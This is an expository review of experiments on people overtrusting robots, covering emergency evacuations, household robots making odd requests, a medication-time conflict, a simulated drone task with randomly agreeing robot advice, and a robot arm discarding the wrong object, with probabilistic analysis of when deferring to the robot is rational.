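There is some reason to trust virtual reality for this kind of experiment. In *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, researchers ran a preregistered recreation of an earlier physical experiment in a virtual building. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar exits were nearby. Participants' exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in both versions.

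This suggests that the headset does not by itself make people follow robots, but that test involved a much milder emergency. Taking a longer route to safety during a fire alarm means accepting some inconvenience and a possible risk, while the UC Merced robot led people towards visible fire or a gunman. Participants knew that virtual flames could not burn them, which may have made some more willing to walk towards the fire. Researchers could not ethically test this with real danger. The 59% is therefore stronger evidence that a robot's directions can override people's own choice of exit than it is of how many people would follow a robot into a real fire.

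The participants were also all university students. The 2022 design included sessions at both Pennsylvania State University and UC Merced to see whether people on the two campuses behaved differently. That would be a useful check on local habits, but it would not show how older people, who are more likely to depend on a care robot, behave.

### Human likeness

Anthropomorphism (human likeness in a robot's body, voice or manner) made a large difference in this study. If each guided group had about 100 people, the true gap between the humanoid and the other robot could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Human likeness can't be the main reason people followed, since about half followed the less human-looking robot and nobody headed for danger when the robot was off.

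The study compared a humanoid with a pair of arms on a wheeled base. These robots differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which features matter. Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings, and UC Merced's profile mentions faces, voices and gestures as features that may increase risk. Avoiding such features is a reasonable precaution, but researchers would have to change them one at a time to know which to remove.

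People may also have followed the humanoid because its resemblance to a person made it seem more intelligent. Participants may have concluded that it knew the way and so underestimated the chance that it was wrong. The ratings they gave before the emergency could help to separate this explanation from companionship. If people followed the humanoid because it seemed intelligent, its intelligence rating should be a better predictor of who followed it than its ratings for being likable or alive.

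홍 reports that participants who liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger. This fits the idea of the robot as a companion, but people who like robots may also think they work well or be curious about what they will do next. Curiosity was a common reason for giving a failed robot another chance in the online mazes. The 2023 protocol also describes an exploratory analysis of many measures, some of which would by chance correlate with following the robot. Holbrook and colleagues planned to repeat any promising result in a preregistered study. Until someone does, the link with liking is a hypothesis to test.

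Other research on human likeness is mixed. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, found modestly greater trust in the most human-like robot than in the least human-like one in a simulated drone task. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) found that people become more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, particularly an expressive one they are talking to. At UC Merced, people still followed the humanoid more often after it had made two errors in front of everyone.

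Both findings can be true, since a person may grow wary of a humanoid and still follow it. The ratings before and after the wrong turns could show whether this happened. If the humanoid's ratings fell more than the other robot's but more people kept following the humanoid, then growing doubts about a human-like robot would be a poor safeguard in an emergency.

### Stress and the urge to stay with a companion

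The researchers' explanation is that severe stress narrows what people see and consider and strengthens an instinct to rely on others. They argue that this instinct becomes a trap when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

Narrowed attention alone is a less plausible explanation, because people in the group with the switched-off robot faced the same fire or shooting and all found a way out or a place to hide. Stress could still explain the result if it narrows people's attention onto the robot. In that case, the most frightened participants in the guided groups should have looked more at the robot, looked less at the exits, and followed the robot more often.

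The 2023 protocol included the measurements for such a test. It used eye tracking to record when people saw the exits and how long they looked at the robot, and head movements to show how widely they searched. It measured fear through changes in pupil size and grip strength. Pupils also respond to light, so flames and smoke could change their size even in a calm person. Grip strength may therefore be the better measure of fear.

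These measurements would still show only that fear is correlated with following the robot. To test whether fear causes people to follow it, the researchers would need a comparison in which the same robot gave equally bad directions when there was no emergency. If just as many people still followed it past the exits, fear would explain little of their behavior.

Independent evidence supports the second part. *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people under acute stress cooperated with potential allies but turned defensive towards those responsible for the pressure. A robot that offers to lead the way in a fire could easily seem like an ally. The finding also suggests that a robot might lose that status if people blamed it for putting them in danger. This could be one reason why errors during the emergency put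 some people off at Georgia Tech when earlier errors had not.

The protocol also measured how close people stayed to the robot, which may be the best evidence of whether they wanted its company. People who want company should stay near the robot even when it stops or hesitates, while those who use it only for information can see where it is heading from a distance. The two people who stood beside the Georgia Tech robot instead of leaving may have wanted company.

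## Home robots that make odd requests or contradict their users

In the staged emergencies, people had seconds to decide and good reason to want a guide. At home, people usually have time to think, so they might be harder to mislead. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* by having a home companion robot ask visitors to do things that a careful guest would hesitate to do.

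### Alone with a friend's robot

The experiment took place in Robot House, a realistic home that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, a follow-up paper by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, explains that the 40 participants came one at a time, supposedly to make lunch with a friend, but found only the friend's robot at home. For some participants, the robot carried out their selections correctly and drove smoothly to its destination. For the others, it got a selection wrong and occasionally set off in the wrong direction.

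The robot then asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. Next, it invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and gave them the password to the friend's account.

Participants who had seen the faults rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, report that 27 of the 40 (68%) poured the juice. Salem and colleagues write that most people followed the laptop requests and that their actions would have breached the friend's privacy, but Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, write that nobody in the experiment did anything that breached digital privacy. Salem's Hertfordshire team ran the experiment, so its account deserves more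 weight, but the juice result is the safest to rely on.

The faults may also have discouraged more people from following the robot's requests than the results suggest. If each group had about 20 people, a difference of less than roughly 30 percentage points in how many complied could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out a collapse in compliance after the faults, but not a moderate drop.

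Still, someone can understandably think less of a robot and do what it asks anyway. On a questionnaire, people rate the robot in general, but when it makes a request, they have to decide something narrower, such as whether the friend wants these letters thrown away. Turning left when it should turn right shows that a robot drives badly, but it is only weak evidence about whether the robot knows what the friend wants done with the post.

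The type of request made a clearer difference. Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness depended on whether they could undo the effects, and Booth and colleagues report that participants were less likely to take irrevocable actions. A person can retrieve letters from a bin until someone empties it, but can't recover orange juice from the soil. This caution looks like good judgement, because the possible loss *L* is larger when no later correction can reduce it. A revocable action also gives people more time to correct the robot, since the friend can come home and ask where the letters are. So participants seem to have paid some attention to *L*, even though the robot's faults, which bear on *p*, had little visible effect on what they did.

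### Courtesy, obedience and the experiment

After the experiment, participants explained in their own words why they had done what the robot asked. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot mode", meaning they had just followed instructions. One wrote that they "thought it was odd but did not question the decision". Six people (15%) expressed regret, and eight (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment. Salem and colleagues point out that knowing this may have influenced more than those eight, because the researchers never asked participants about it directly.

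Most of these answers contain no clear estimate of the robot's reliability. A person on autopilot behaves as if there were no risk, without having judged *p* at all. This can do as much harm as overtrust, but information about how often the robot fails may not help them unless something first makes them stop and think.

Courtesy could explain much of the rest. Unlike the woman in the kitchen, who knows that she wants coffee, a guest doesn't know what the host wants done with the post. The robot belongs to the host and may be acting on instructions, so refusing it can feel like overruling the host. Looking up a recipe on the laptop is reasonable, since it fits the plan for lunch and does little harm if the robot is wrong. Complying with the juice request is harder to defend, because a guest could wait and ask the host.

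The loss would also fall on the friend rather than the guest. A reviewer of the original paper objected that participants in a trust experiment need something at stake. A guest may feel bad about ruining a friend's plant, but risking it is a weak test of whether they would depend on the robot for anything of their own.

Washburn and colleagues suggest that volunteering for a robot study may itself make people more compliant, because they have already agreed to one request. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Women who had agreed to a short telephone survey three days earlier were twice as likely to say yes.

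Booth and colleagues studied people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Their robot waited outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, although 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 lone students let it in. This suggests that people find it fairly easy to refuse an unfamiliar robot that gives no reason for its request, but much harder when the robot has an apparent purpose. A robot in a friend's kitchen already has one. According to Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*, only one of the 108 participants asked the robot whether it had card access.

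People will also obey a robot when it makes a request that involves no factual claim. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a robot or human coach urged participants to keep practising a visual search task after they asked to stop. Participants continued for up to 11 minutes at a robot's request, though they complied less with robots than with a human. People can give in to a robot's repeated urging without overestimating the robot. In the Hertfordshire study, some participants compared their situation to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, and others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

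Courtesy and obedience therefore explain the Hertfordshire result at least as well as overtrust does. Obedience can still be dangerous if the robot looks after someone vulnerable. Salem and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning robot that repeatedly reminds a person with dementia to take the same dose. The person could take an overdose out of obedience as easily as out of trust.

### How bad the error was and when it came

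The Hertfordshire visitors may also have overlooked the robot's errors because occasionally driving the wrong way does no real harm. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues tested whether more harmful errors make people less willing to depend on a home robot. Their analysis covered 154 people recruited online, who followed an illustrated interactive story in which they imagined living with a humanoid robot called Jace.

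Jace performed ten tasks for each participant. One group saw no errors. The other four groups saw errors only in the first three and last three tasks. The researchers varied whether each set of three errors was serious or trivial, based on ratings from an earlier group of people. The serious errors included putting the user's phone in a toaster to charge it, leaving the pet hamster out in the cold, and bringing a dishwashing tablet instead of paracetamol. The trivial ones included picking the wrong puzzle piece and leaving a drink out of reach.

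When the kitchen then caught fire, participants could let Jace deal with it, deal with it alone, fight it together with Jace, or get out with Jace and call the fire brigade. Those who had seen no errors were especially likely to leave the fire to Jace, while those who had seen serious errors at both the start and the end of their time with Jace were especially likely to deal with it alone and unlikely to want Jace's help. Many people who decided not to trust Jace gave its errors as the reason.

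Here, unlike at Hertfordshire, errors clearly changed people's choices. The greater harm may be the reason, but participants also faced different decisions. Putting out a fire depends on the robot's competence, so its past errors are relevant in a way that they aren't to pouring juice into a plant. Rejecting a robot by choosing an option on a screen is also easier than refusing one that is waiting for an answer in the same room. The choice is an imperfect measure of trust, because getting out and calling the fire brigade is sensible however good the robot is.

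Rossi and colleagues also concluded that serious errors damage trust more when they come early, but their evidence for this is weak. In the online story, one group saw serious errors first and trivial ones last, and another saw them in the opposite order. Comparing these groups would test the effect of timing, but neither group's choices differed reliably from chance.

The rest of the evidence comes from six people who each visited Robot House twice a week for three weeks. They played games, ordered groceries and watched a film with a Care-O-bot 4, a service robot. The robot made serious errors on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. In one error, it told a visitor something personal that the participant had confided. For another, the experimenter rushed into the kitchen and announced that the robot had left the gas on. On the final day, the robot reported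 a fire in the garage.

All three people who had seen the errors on the last day were willing to let the robot deal with the fire or help with it, but none of the three who had seen them on the first day were. With six people, a split this complete would occur about one time in ten even if timing made no difference. The result is still worrying, because the more trusting group had seen the errors more recently. If it holds up, a serious error may do least to make people cautious when they have lived with a robot for some time.

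### When the robot's record contradicts the user's memory

Unlike a guest guessing what a friend wants, someone taking their own medicine can compare a robot's advice with their memory. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when the two conflict. They showed 176 people an online video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a robot called Furhat that manages a family's health. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then says it is 4 p.m. and time for the afternoon medication. The user remembers that the medication is due at 5 p.m.

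The researchers made four versions of the video, varying how transparent and how sociable the robot was. In the low-transparency versions, the robot gave the time without explaining it. In the high-transparency versions, it answered the user's doubts with an explanation and details from its records, including the use of an iPad through the family's shared account. The robot was either strictly businesslike or sociable, with greetings, gestures and references to earlier conversations.

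Participants then imagined being the user and said when they would take the medication. Of the 176 participants, 113 (64%) chose the robot's time and 53 (30%) chose the remembered time. Afterwards, they said what they thought had most likely caused the disagreement. The table shows the four most common explanations.

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Number of people | Chose the robot's time |
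|---|---|---|
| The user's own error | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A fault or wrong information in the robot | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| A clock change | 16 | 10 (63%) |

To correct an error, people must first notice that something is wrong. Participants almost certainly did so here, because the video centred on the disagreement. The next step is to identify the source of the error, and the 55 people who blamed the user and followed the robot may have gone wrong there. But 28 people suspected the robot, or a change somebody had made to it, and still chose the robot's time. If the robot was wrong, they had identified the right kind of source but failed when deciding whether to overrule it. Some of the Hertfordshire participants failed at the same step, since they recognised that the robot was faulty and followed it anyway.

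Designing a robot to make its errors easier to see will not help someone who has already seen them. Transparency changed whom people blamed much more than what they did. With the less transparent robot, 50% blamed the user and 5% thought somebody had changed the information. With the more transparent one, these figures were 22% and 35%. In comparison, 69% of people with the less transparent robot chose the robot's time, as did 59% of those with the more transparent one. That difference could be due to chance, but a study of this size could also miss a real effect of about ten points.

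There are several reasons to be careful with the figure of 28. Participants chose a time before they gave a cause, so some may have begun to suspect the robot only when the researchers asked for an explanation. Others may have suspected that somebody had changed the schedule but still thought the new time was right, for example because a partner had updated it on a doctor's advice. The video never showed which time was correct. People who suspected the robot or a change to its information were also much less likely to follow it than those who blamed the user (40% against 87%), so doubt does seem to offer some protection.

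Following the robot is reasonable for people who think they have misremembered, since machines are usually better than people at keeping schedules. It is harder to defend for people who suspect the robot is faulty, because they can't undo swallowing a pill, while waiting until five gives them an hour to read the label or call a pharmacist. With many medicines, taking a dose an hour early or late makes no difference, so following the robot carries little risk. But the participants could not have known this if they didn't know what the medicine was for.

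Wang and colleagues suggest that people follow the robot partly because accepting an instruction takes less effort than questioning it. The trust ratings fit this explanation, because participants who followed the robot trusted its performance only slightly more than those who relied on memory (4.7 versus 4.3 out of 7), and the difference could be chance. However, the memory belonged to a fictional person, and participants might have been less willing to give up their own.

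### How trust builds up over weeks of use

Most of these people had only just met the robot. Ullrich and colleagues studied longer use in their simulated four-week safari, during which the robot fed the cat. Before the trip, each participant saw a video of the robot preparing food properly or failing to, and read customer reviews that were enthusiastic or disappointed. Participants rated their trust in the robot before leaving and again after each week, and the researchers counted how often participants gave up an outing to check on the cat.

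| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4, with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58%) had died. Cats died somewhat less often with people who owned a pet in real life (51%) than with people who didn't (63%), but this difference could be due to chance.

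Most of the increase in trust came in the first week, after only seven feedings. Boredom may have contributed to the drop in checking, since participants disliked the drive, but they also reported trusting the robot more as they checked less, which suggests that habit or boredom was not the only reason.

The effect of early warnings faded quickly. Before the trip, people who had seen the robot mishandle the food rated their trust in it at 3.5, compared with 6.5 among those who had seen it succeed. After a week of successful feeding, the ratings were 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the video nor the reviews had a clear effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. A manufacturer that demonstrates its robot's limits may therefore make customers cautious for only a few days. This seems to conflict with the finding at Robot House, where early errors damaged the six participants' trust the most.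 But those errors happened to the participants themselves and were more serious than a failed demonstration, so both findings could be right.

A feeding robot that fails on one day in ten, independently of what happened the day before, would have about a one-in-nine chance of getting through three weeks without a failure. Three good weeks therefore don't show that it is safe to leave a robot alone with an animal that will die if the robot fails. Visiting the village every other day would have been enough to catch the failure in time, because the cat could survive for two and a half days without food. This schedule would have left half the days free for outings, and participants checked almost that often on average in the first week.

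Trust fell sharply after the failures, to below its starting level, but by then it was too late to save most of the imaginary cats. The small rise in checks that week is hard to interpret, because the count includes days before the robot failed and days when it may have been too late to save the cat. It is also easier to take risks with an imaginary cat than a real one. Participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, but they could not know this. Most were students or people with an academic background, and the average age was 26.

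Ullrich and colleagues argue that the same pattern will appear with most technology. Designers build and test a machine for ordinary conditions, so its owner sees it succeed repeatedly and trusts it more and more, until they rely on it in conditions it can't handle. This problem is especially likely with goal inference, because what a person wants can change while everything the robot sees stays the same. If the woman in the kitchen has coffee every morning, a robot that always makes coffee will be right for weeks without inferring anything. She can learn almost nothing from those weeks about what it will do on the first morning she wants something else.

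## Random advice on whom to shoot

In their two drone experiments, Holbrook and colleagues recorded each participant's judgement before the robot spoke, whereas nobody recorded what the students in the virtual fire first meant to do. Participants said whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot agree or disagree, and could then change their answer. The experiments therefore show how often people abandon a correct judgement because of the robot's advice, which was random.

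### The task and the robots

Participants controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 places. At each one, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the robot gave its opinion, they answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

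To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told participants that civilians would die if enemies got away, so refusing to fire could also lead to deaths.

The robot said that it was programmed to process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the participant would make the final decision. It could not process images. It turned towards the pictures as if it were looking at them, then agreed with half of the participant's answers and disagreed with half, regardless of whether the answers were right. In the practice trial it always agreed.

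The first experiment had 135 students. A life-sized humanoid robot stood in the room with 66 of them, and the other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height. In the second, 423 people in the United States took part online, each with one of three virtual robots. One was the same humanoid, and another was a box-like machine that had cameras and talked just as much. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud but gave its opinions only as text.

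| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Change in confidence when the robot agreed and the person kept their answer | +16 | +16 |
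| Change in confidence when the robot disagreed and the person kept their answer | −9 | −8 |
| Change in confidence when the person switched to the robot's answer | 0 | +4 |

Hardly anyone changed their answer when the robot agreed, so being asked the same question twice does not explain the reversals. Participants also acted on their new answers. After the robot disagreed, their decision about the missile contradicted their first identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

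The robot agreed or disagreed at random, yet its agreement made people noticeably more confident. People almost always kept the answers it agreed with, including the wrong ones.

### How many correct answers people gave up

In the first experiment, 72% of people's first answers were right. If that rate also held when the robot disagreed, people started with 72 right answers in every 100 disagreements. They reversed 58 answers and finished with 54 right, so they must have given up 38 of the 72 correct answers and fixed 20 of the 28 wrong ones. When the robot objected to a correct answer, people therefore kept it slightly less than half of the time.

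UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release about the experiments, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. These figures apply only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials in the first experiment, final accuracy would have been about 63%.

The same calculation does not work for the second experiment, because its averages would imply that people gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite in both experiments. A possible explanation is that first answers in the disagreement trials were more accurate than the overall 65%. After hearing the robot disagree, people gave a correct final answer 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance.

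Participants amplified the robot's errors by abandoning correct judgements. The robot could not fire anything, so its wrong opinion did no harm until a person adopted it. The participants were also better placed to resist than many people are in daily life, because they had all committed to an answer before hearing the robot's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves first in this way.

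### When it is rational to defer

One objection is that participants were unsure, and unsure people should listen to advice. Their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100. In the first experiment, it averaged 49 for answers they later reversed and 66 for those they kept despite the robot's disagreement, so they tended to defer when they had more reason to.

Let *p* again be the chance that the robot is wrong, and let *q* be the chance that the person's own first answer is wrong. There are only two possible answers, so when the person and the robot disagree, exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that they disagree and the robot is right is *q* × (1 − *p*), and the chance that they disagree and the person is right is *p* × (1 − *q*). The first is larger when *q* is greater than *p*. A well-calibrated person therefore switches only when the robot is less likely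 to be wrong about that target than they are. If they don't know *p*, they can use their best estimate, because its uncertainty doesn't affect a single decision.

In the first experiment, *q* was about 0.28 on average and *p* was 0.5, so anyone who knew the robot was guessing should usually have ignored it. But a participant who expected the robot to be wrong one time in five would calculate a 61% chance that it was right when it disagreed with them, so switching would be sensible.

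Participants seem to have thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. People who thought the robot was more intelligent also reversed more of their answers, which suggests that they trusted its competence and were not just obeying it. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

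Their belief was wrong, but the researchers had encouraged it. The researchers warned participants that the robot could make mistakes but didn't tell them it was guessing, and most people would expect an image-processing robot to do better than chance. Participants overtrusted the robot, since they underestimated *p*, but their reasoning was sound for at least the first few targets.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following advice too often from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. In the first experiment, people's accuracy after a disagreement dropped from 72% to 54%. If they had reversed the same share of answers at random, it would have dropped to 46%. They had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong, which prevented about 8 of those 26 points of loss. Most of the loss came from how often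 they deferred.

Confidence protects people more when it is high. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students reasoning questions and then challenged the correct answer that each student was surest of. Confidence in these answers averaged 95%. When an AI assistant simply stated the other answer, and the students had never learned whether its earlier hints were right, between 16% and 19% gave way. This is a much smaller share than in the drone task, though the questions and the adviser were also different. The woman who wants coffee is probably more like these students than the people in the drone task, because she does not have to recall what she wants from a picture she saw for less than a second.

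### Whether feedback could have exposed the robot

Without feedback, participants could judge the robot only by how often it agreed with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the expected rate of agreement between two independent judges, which in the notation used here is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *pq*. With *q* at 0.28, a robot that guesses agrees 50% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees 63% of the time. Over 12 targets, the guessing robot would agree six times on average and the better robot seven or eight times. Even a careful participant could not have told them apart by counting, because the better robot would agree six times or fewer in about a quarter of runs.

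People can learn which advisers to trust from subtler clues if they have enough time. Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with spoken advice from four virtual advisers who were right either 80% or 60% of the time. The more accurate advisers had more influence, even among people who weren't told after each trial whether they had been right. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people lose the most trust in an adviser when it contradicts a judgment they feel sure of. But each adviser appeared about 100 times, while people in the drone task had only 12 trials, and that task was designed to keep them unsure.

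Judging advisers by agreement can also mislead. When Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisers' agreement and accuracy separately, people without feedback gave higher competence ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, regardless of accuracy. The robot's agreement in the practice trial may have earned it some trust this way.

Feedback would have helped a well-calibrated person quickly. Suppose someone expects the robot to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get four out of five targets right. If they then learn that it got two of the next four right, their estimate falls to six out of nine, or 67%. That is below their own accuracy of 72%, so they should stop deferring except on targets they feel unusually unsure about.

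Jones and colleagues tested how real people respond. In the main part of their experiment, students discussed four questions with an AI chatbot that was either always right or always wrong. The chatbot then argued against the correct answer each student was surest of. When students had learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded 67% of them and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded 38% and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Four wrong answers in a row measurably reduced the chatbot's influence only when students were told the answers were wrong.

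Even feedback was not enough when people were unsure. In another of their experiments, a chatbot that had just been exposed as wrong four times still persuaded 61% of students on a final question they had little confidence about. The chatbot could argue its case at length, which the drone robot did not do, so it may have been more persuasive.

### Physical presence and human likeness

Holbrook and colleagues expected the robot to influence people more when it stood in the room than when it was projected. They found no difference in how often people reversed their identifications, in their decisions to kill or in their confidence. The estimate is imprecise enough that a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Presence may also matter less when a robot is only giving an opinion about a picture, as the drone robot was. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people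 were more likely to throw books in the trash when the robot suggesting it was in the room, but that robot was asking for something odd.

Human likeness had a small effect. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the talking box did, and 65.1% when the box gave its opinion as text. The small difference seems to come from conversation, since the humanoid, with its face and body, didn't change more answers than the talking box. The gap was much larger, at 20 points, in the virtual emergencies, where participants had to decide whether to go along with a companion rather than whether to believe a classification. People also rated the humanoid only slightly more human-like than the text box, so this may have been a weak test of human likeness.

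Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they cannot show that people defer more to robots than to other people. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, then received written advice. Those advised by the robot changed their choice in 20 of 41 cases, and those advised by the person did so in 10 of 21, nearly the same rate. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors, but they suggest that much of the deference in the drone task could be the kind people show to any partner, human or robot.

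### Soldiers and simulated targets

The participants in the drone task were students and members of the public, and people with military training may be harder to sway. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated young people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Both groups could revise their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed 14% of their answers and the others 23%. These rates include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The advice was randomly right about half of the time, so it should have contradicted people in about half of the trials. The rates after disagreement were therefore at most roughly 28% and 46%.

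Both rates are lower than those in the drone task, but the cadets also needed less help. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the comparison group, so by the rule above they should have deferred less. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in testing, which made almost no difference to the comparison group.

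Professional soldiers may instead distrust AI advice. *Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One reader of the blog wondered whether the soldiers were more careful because they knew researchers were watching, an objection that also applies to the drone task.

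Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and participants knew that nobody was being killed. Participants still seem to have cared about the outcome, because they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. They therefore resisted the robot more when following it would have meant killing someone.

The robot in these experiments only gave advice. Participants could take as long as they liked to judge the picture, and the robot's error had no effect unless they changed their own answer. A household robot that has misunderstood a request, however, is already moving and will carry out the mistake unless the person stops it.

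## A robot that fetches the wrong thing

A robot can misread a request and then competently do the wrong thing. *HEIR* (2026) describes a robot that uses people's gaze to work out what they want. In one example, a participant said "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the same table. Without gaze data, the robot picked up the wrong one.

To stop an error like this, the person has to recognise it before the robot finishes. The most direct evidence of how easily people miss or excuse such errors comes from the experiment in which a robot arm threw away a thermos instead of a water bottle, although the participants only watched the robot.

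### Betting on a robot that throws away the wrong object

Violette and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before they began. The 326 participants, aged 18 to 78, saw only a description of the task and a photograph of the table before placing their first bet on either the robot or a coin toss. Each person then watched one of eleven videos. One showed the robot succeeding at once. Five ended in a failure: a slip, a lapse, or one of three mistakes. The other five showed the same failures, but the robot then put the bottle in the trash. Everyone bet again, watched the robot succeed, placed a third bet and watched another success.

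The table shows how the expected-success score, which runs from −5 to 5, changed between the first and second bets. Where Violette and colleagues report it, the table also shows how many people mentioned the failure when explaining their second bet.

| What the robot did | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded | Mentioned the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle about (slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 | 14 of 30 |
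| Froze (lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 | 12 of 28 |
| Put a marker in a mug (mistake) | −1.68 | +1.13 | – |
| Put a stapler in the trash (mistake) | −0.67 | +0.61 | 3 of 30 |
| Put a thermos in the trash (mistake) | +0.19 | +1.93 | 5 of 26 |
| Succeeded at once | – | +1.31 | – |

On average, the three mistakes lowered expectations by about 0.7 points, and the slip and the lapse lowered them by about 2.9. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but this comparison was not registered, and the registered test gave only weak evidence. The estimates for single videos are also rough, so the true drop for the thermos mistake could be 1.5 points.

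People's explanations support the same conclusion for two of the mistakes. Of those who had seen a slip or a lapse, 45% mentioned the failure, compared with 14% of those who had seen the robot throw away a stapler or a thermos. The mistake with the marker may be an exception. Of the 145 people whose video ended in a failure, 54 gave that failure as their main reason for betting against the robot. If the researchers counted in the same way throughout, about 20 of the 31 people in the marker group must have done so, a higher share than for the slip. The evidence that people judge mistakes leniently therefore comes mostly from videos in which the robot put the wrong object in the right place. Making tea instead of coffee is an error of this kind, since a hot drink still ends up in the mug.

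### Missing a mistake and excusing it

Fetching the thermos or the stapler did little to lower people's expectations of the robot, but for different reasons. Many people did not see the thermos as an error. About 11 of 26 viewers (42%) judged that attempt a success, even though the question specifically asked whether the robot had moved the plastic water bottle. Those who had bet on the robot then lost two dollars, which should have made them realize that something was wrong, but the group's average expectations still did not fall.

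In contrast, nearly everyone who saw the stapler go into the trash must have known that the robot had failed. Across the ten videos other than the thermos failure, only about eight people disagreed with the researchers about whether the robot had succeeded. But the stapler viewers mostly didn't hold the error against the robot.

One of them explained that they had seen the robot move the stapler successfully and so believed in its abilities, but were "not so sure it will pick up the right item". This viewer took the smooth movement as evidence that the robot could grip and carry things, but not that it would choose correctly. Other people may assume that a robot that moves well will also choose well. Violette and colleagues suggest that viewers may see the task as a pick and a place, and give the robot partial credit for getting the place right. They also suggest that people may mind a wrong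 object less than a wrong destination. Either idea would explain why the marker, which was the wrong object in the wrong place, did more damage.

Some viewers of the marker video thought the robot was disobedient rather than incapable. This matters for the second step of a correction, in which the person works out where the error came from. Someone who thinks the robot disobeyed may repeat the order more firmly, which won't help if the robot misunderstood it.

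People also mistook errors of understanding for physical ones. When asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% of participants gave an answer that did not match the researchers' label, mostly because they said yes after a lapse or a mistake. The question is ambiguous, since a robot that never touches the bottle has in some sense had difficulty moving it. But if people do confuse the two kinds of error, the woman in the kitchen might see the robot pass over the coffee jar, conclude that it can't grip the lid, and loosen it for next time.

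### How quickly success repaired the damage

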